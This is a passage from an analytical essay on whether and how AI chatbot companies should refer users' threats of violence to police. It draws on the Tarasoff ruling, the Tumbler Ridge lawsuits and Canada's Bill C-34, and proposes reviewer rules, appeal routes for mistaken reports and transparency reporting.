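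The therapists' duty comes from a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In 1985 California's legislature replaced this standard with something closer to a rule, which requires a serious threat and an identifiable victim. The Florida analyst's threat against his former girlfriend would meet that test, but the school timetable case would not.

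The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting, Bond reports. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It is uncertain whether the company has a duty to report under current law, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. That claim could succeed even if OpenAI has no duty to call the police.

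People who want to extend the therapists' duty argue that a company whose staff have read a threat, judged it serious and banned the user knows enough to act. Opponents reply that the California court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A reviewer has never met the user and usually has no clinical training. The duty could also backfire. If it arises only when staff read a conversation, a company can avoid it by reading fewer conversations. A duty to find every threat would prevent this, but it would require companies to monitor everyone.

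The duty may do harm even among therapists. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states over time and estimated that compulsory warning laws raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients confide less or therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because it is hard to isolate one law's effect on a state's homicide rate. Still, chatbot users could easily react as patients might and take their plans to a service that nobody monitors.

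### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, partly in response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill, as published on the Parliament of Canada website, would require large chatbot companies to publish a digital safety plan. The plan would include their criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police of messages that give reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It would also give the number of notifications and name each police force that received one.

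A company with no criteria could comply by disclosing that it has none, but that would be embarrassing, so the bill may lead companies to adopt criteria without requiring them to. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Fines for some breaches of the act could reach 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Torys in *Bill C-34* (2026).

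British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but objected that it doesn't require AI companies to report violent content to the police, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The federal minister, Marc Miller, told her that the government wants guidelines to cover such reporting.

A compulsory duty to report would prevent executives from withholding a report just to protect the company's image. But if the law punished missed reports and ignored needless ones, companies would have a strong incentive to move to the bottom row of the table above. Guidelines seem the better start, as long as the regulator states a threshold and collects information on what the police find.

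The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects from the other side that the bill exposes private conversations to the police. It cites a section requiring a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to hurt someone and direct them to a crisis service, which might include the police. That reading seems strained, since the section directs the user to a service and doesn't send the conversation there. The worry about published criteria is more plausible, because a company that has to publish its number of referrals may feel pressure to increase it.

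The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The bill would then have to pass the House and the Senate. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP who said the government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. If the bill passed in spring 2027, companies might wait until well into 2028 for guidelines on referrals.

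### Who should have the final say

Investigators know the case best, and letting them act alone is quick. But they may see so many disturbing conversations that their sense of what is normal shifts, and they have no special authority to decide how many needless police visits are acceptable. Lawyers know what the company may disclose, but their job is to protect the company, and its legal risk is not a reliable measure of how dangerous a user is. Executives can fairly set the company's policy, and the public can hold them responsible for it. But they know less about each case than the investigators do, and they have more reason to think about publicity.

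OpenAI's investigators and lawyers both report to Kwon, its chief strategy officer. This could help settle disputes quickly, but it also puts one executive in charge of assessing the danger and the legal risk. Bond quotes Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, who objects that nobody examines these safety systems except people who profit from them.

An outside panel would be more independent, but it would be slower and would expose the user's messages to more strangers. Child protection already has something like one. In its child safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explains that NCMEC, the US clearing house, reviews the company's reports and sends them on to the police. A similar body for threats of violence could compare reports from several companies and would learn which ones the police found useful. It would need staff at night and at weekends because threats need a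 prompt response.

The number of people who must agree matters as much as their job titles. Suppose three reviewers each catch 60% of dangerous users and mistake 1% of harmless users for dangerous ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If any one of them can refer a case, they catch 94% of dangerous users and refer 3% of harmless ones. If two must agree, they catch 65% and refer only 0.03%. Real reviewers share many mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but requiring a second signature still raises the threshold for referral.

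The best arrangement is probably to divide the decision. Executives would set the threshold in advance, with outside advice, and answer for it publicly. Two investigators would apply it to each case, or one if the danger is immediate, and lawyers would advise on what the company may send. Anyone who stops a referral the investigators recommended would have to sign a written reason. An outside panel could examine a random sample of past referrals and dismissals every few months, since delay does no harm at that stage.

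### Users reported by mistake

A user who loses an account can appeal, but OpenAI has announced no appeal process for users it reports to the police. Bill C-34 has a similar gap. Under the bill, if a social media company hides a post because it appears to be an intimate image shared without consent, the person who posted it can argue against the decision and then ask for reconsideration. The bill gives chatbot users a contact person for complaints, but no similar way to challenge a decision to send their messages to the police.

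A company can't reasonably ask a suspected attacker for comment before it calls the police. It could tell the user about the report afterwards, perhaps after 90 days, unless the police asked for a delay. If the user then showed that the company had misread a story, the company could send the police a correction. The correction matters because a mistaken report can count against the same person later. In the invented meeting about the school timetable, the lawyer knew that police had asked about the user the year before. If that inquiry had begun with another company's mistake, it should not have counted against the user at all.

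The user's family may also need to hear about the correction. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. If the teenager wins an appeal, the parents should be told that too.

What a company sends the police also affects the user's safety. To protect privacy, the company should leave out unrelated messages about the user's health or marriage. But officers who see only the worst messages may arrive expecting a gunman. A referral should include the chatbot's replies, any mention that the user is writing a novel, and a plain statement of what the company doesn't know, such as whether the user owns a weapon. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer says the chatbot's replies were missing in his client's case.

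### What a public report should contain

The first of OpenAI's promised Community Safety Reports will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that OpenAI promises to explain how it detects, investigates and responds to violence, and to include policy changes, anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has committed to sharing "meaningful findings", but it will decide what counts as meaningful. It will also choose the examples, which will probably be more flattering than a random selection.

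A useful report would follow cases from beginning to end. With invented figures, it might state that staff investigated 4,000 accounts and referred 210, and that two reviewers working separately agreed on 140 of those. The police replied about 90, found a weapon or preparations in 12 and found nothing in 50, and the other 28 were still open. Managers blocked nine referrals that investigators had recommended. In a random sample of 1,000 dismissed accounts, outside assessors would have escalated four. Readers could learn more from these figures than from success stories, including that the company didn't know the outcome of the 120 referrals without a reply.

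The report would also need to explain how the company counts referrals. OpenAI's child safety report does this well by noting that several reports may concern the same user. Without such a note, readers can't tell whether 200 referrals involve 200 people or 150. Separating referrals from police requests would also help. OpenAI lists 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026, far fewer than the referrals it made on its own initiative in the following quarter.

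Bill C-34 would require some of this, including the number of notifications and the police forces involved, which is more than OpenAI has promised. But companies would give the circumstances of each notification only to the regulator, since publishing them could harm an investigation. The published criteria might also be vague, because companies could leave out confidential technical information. And the bill doesn't require companies to report what the police found, so a published plan could comply fully without showing whether the company's referrals were right.
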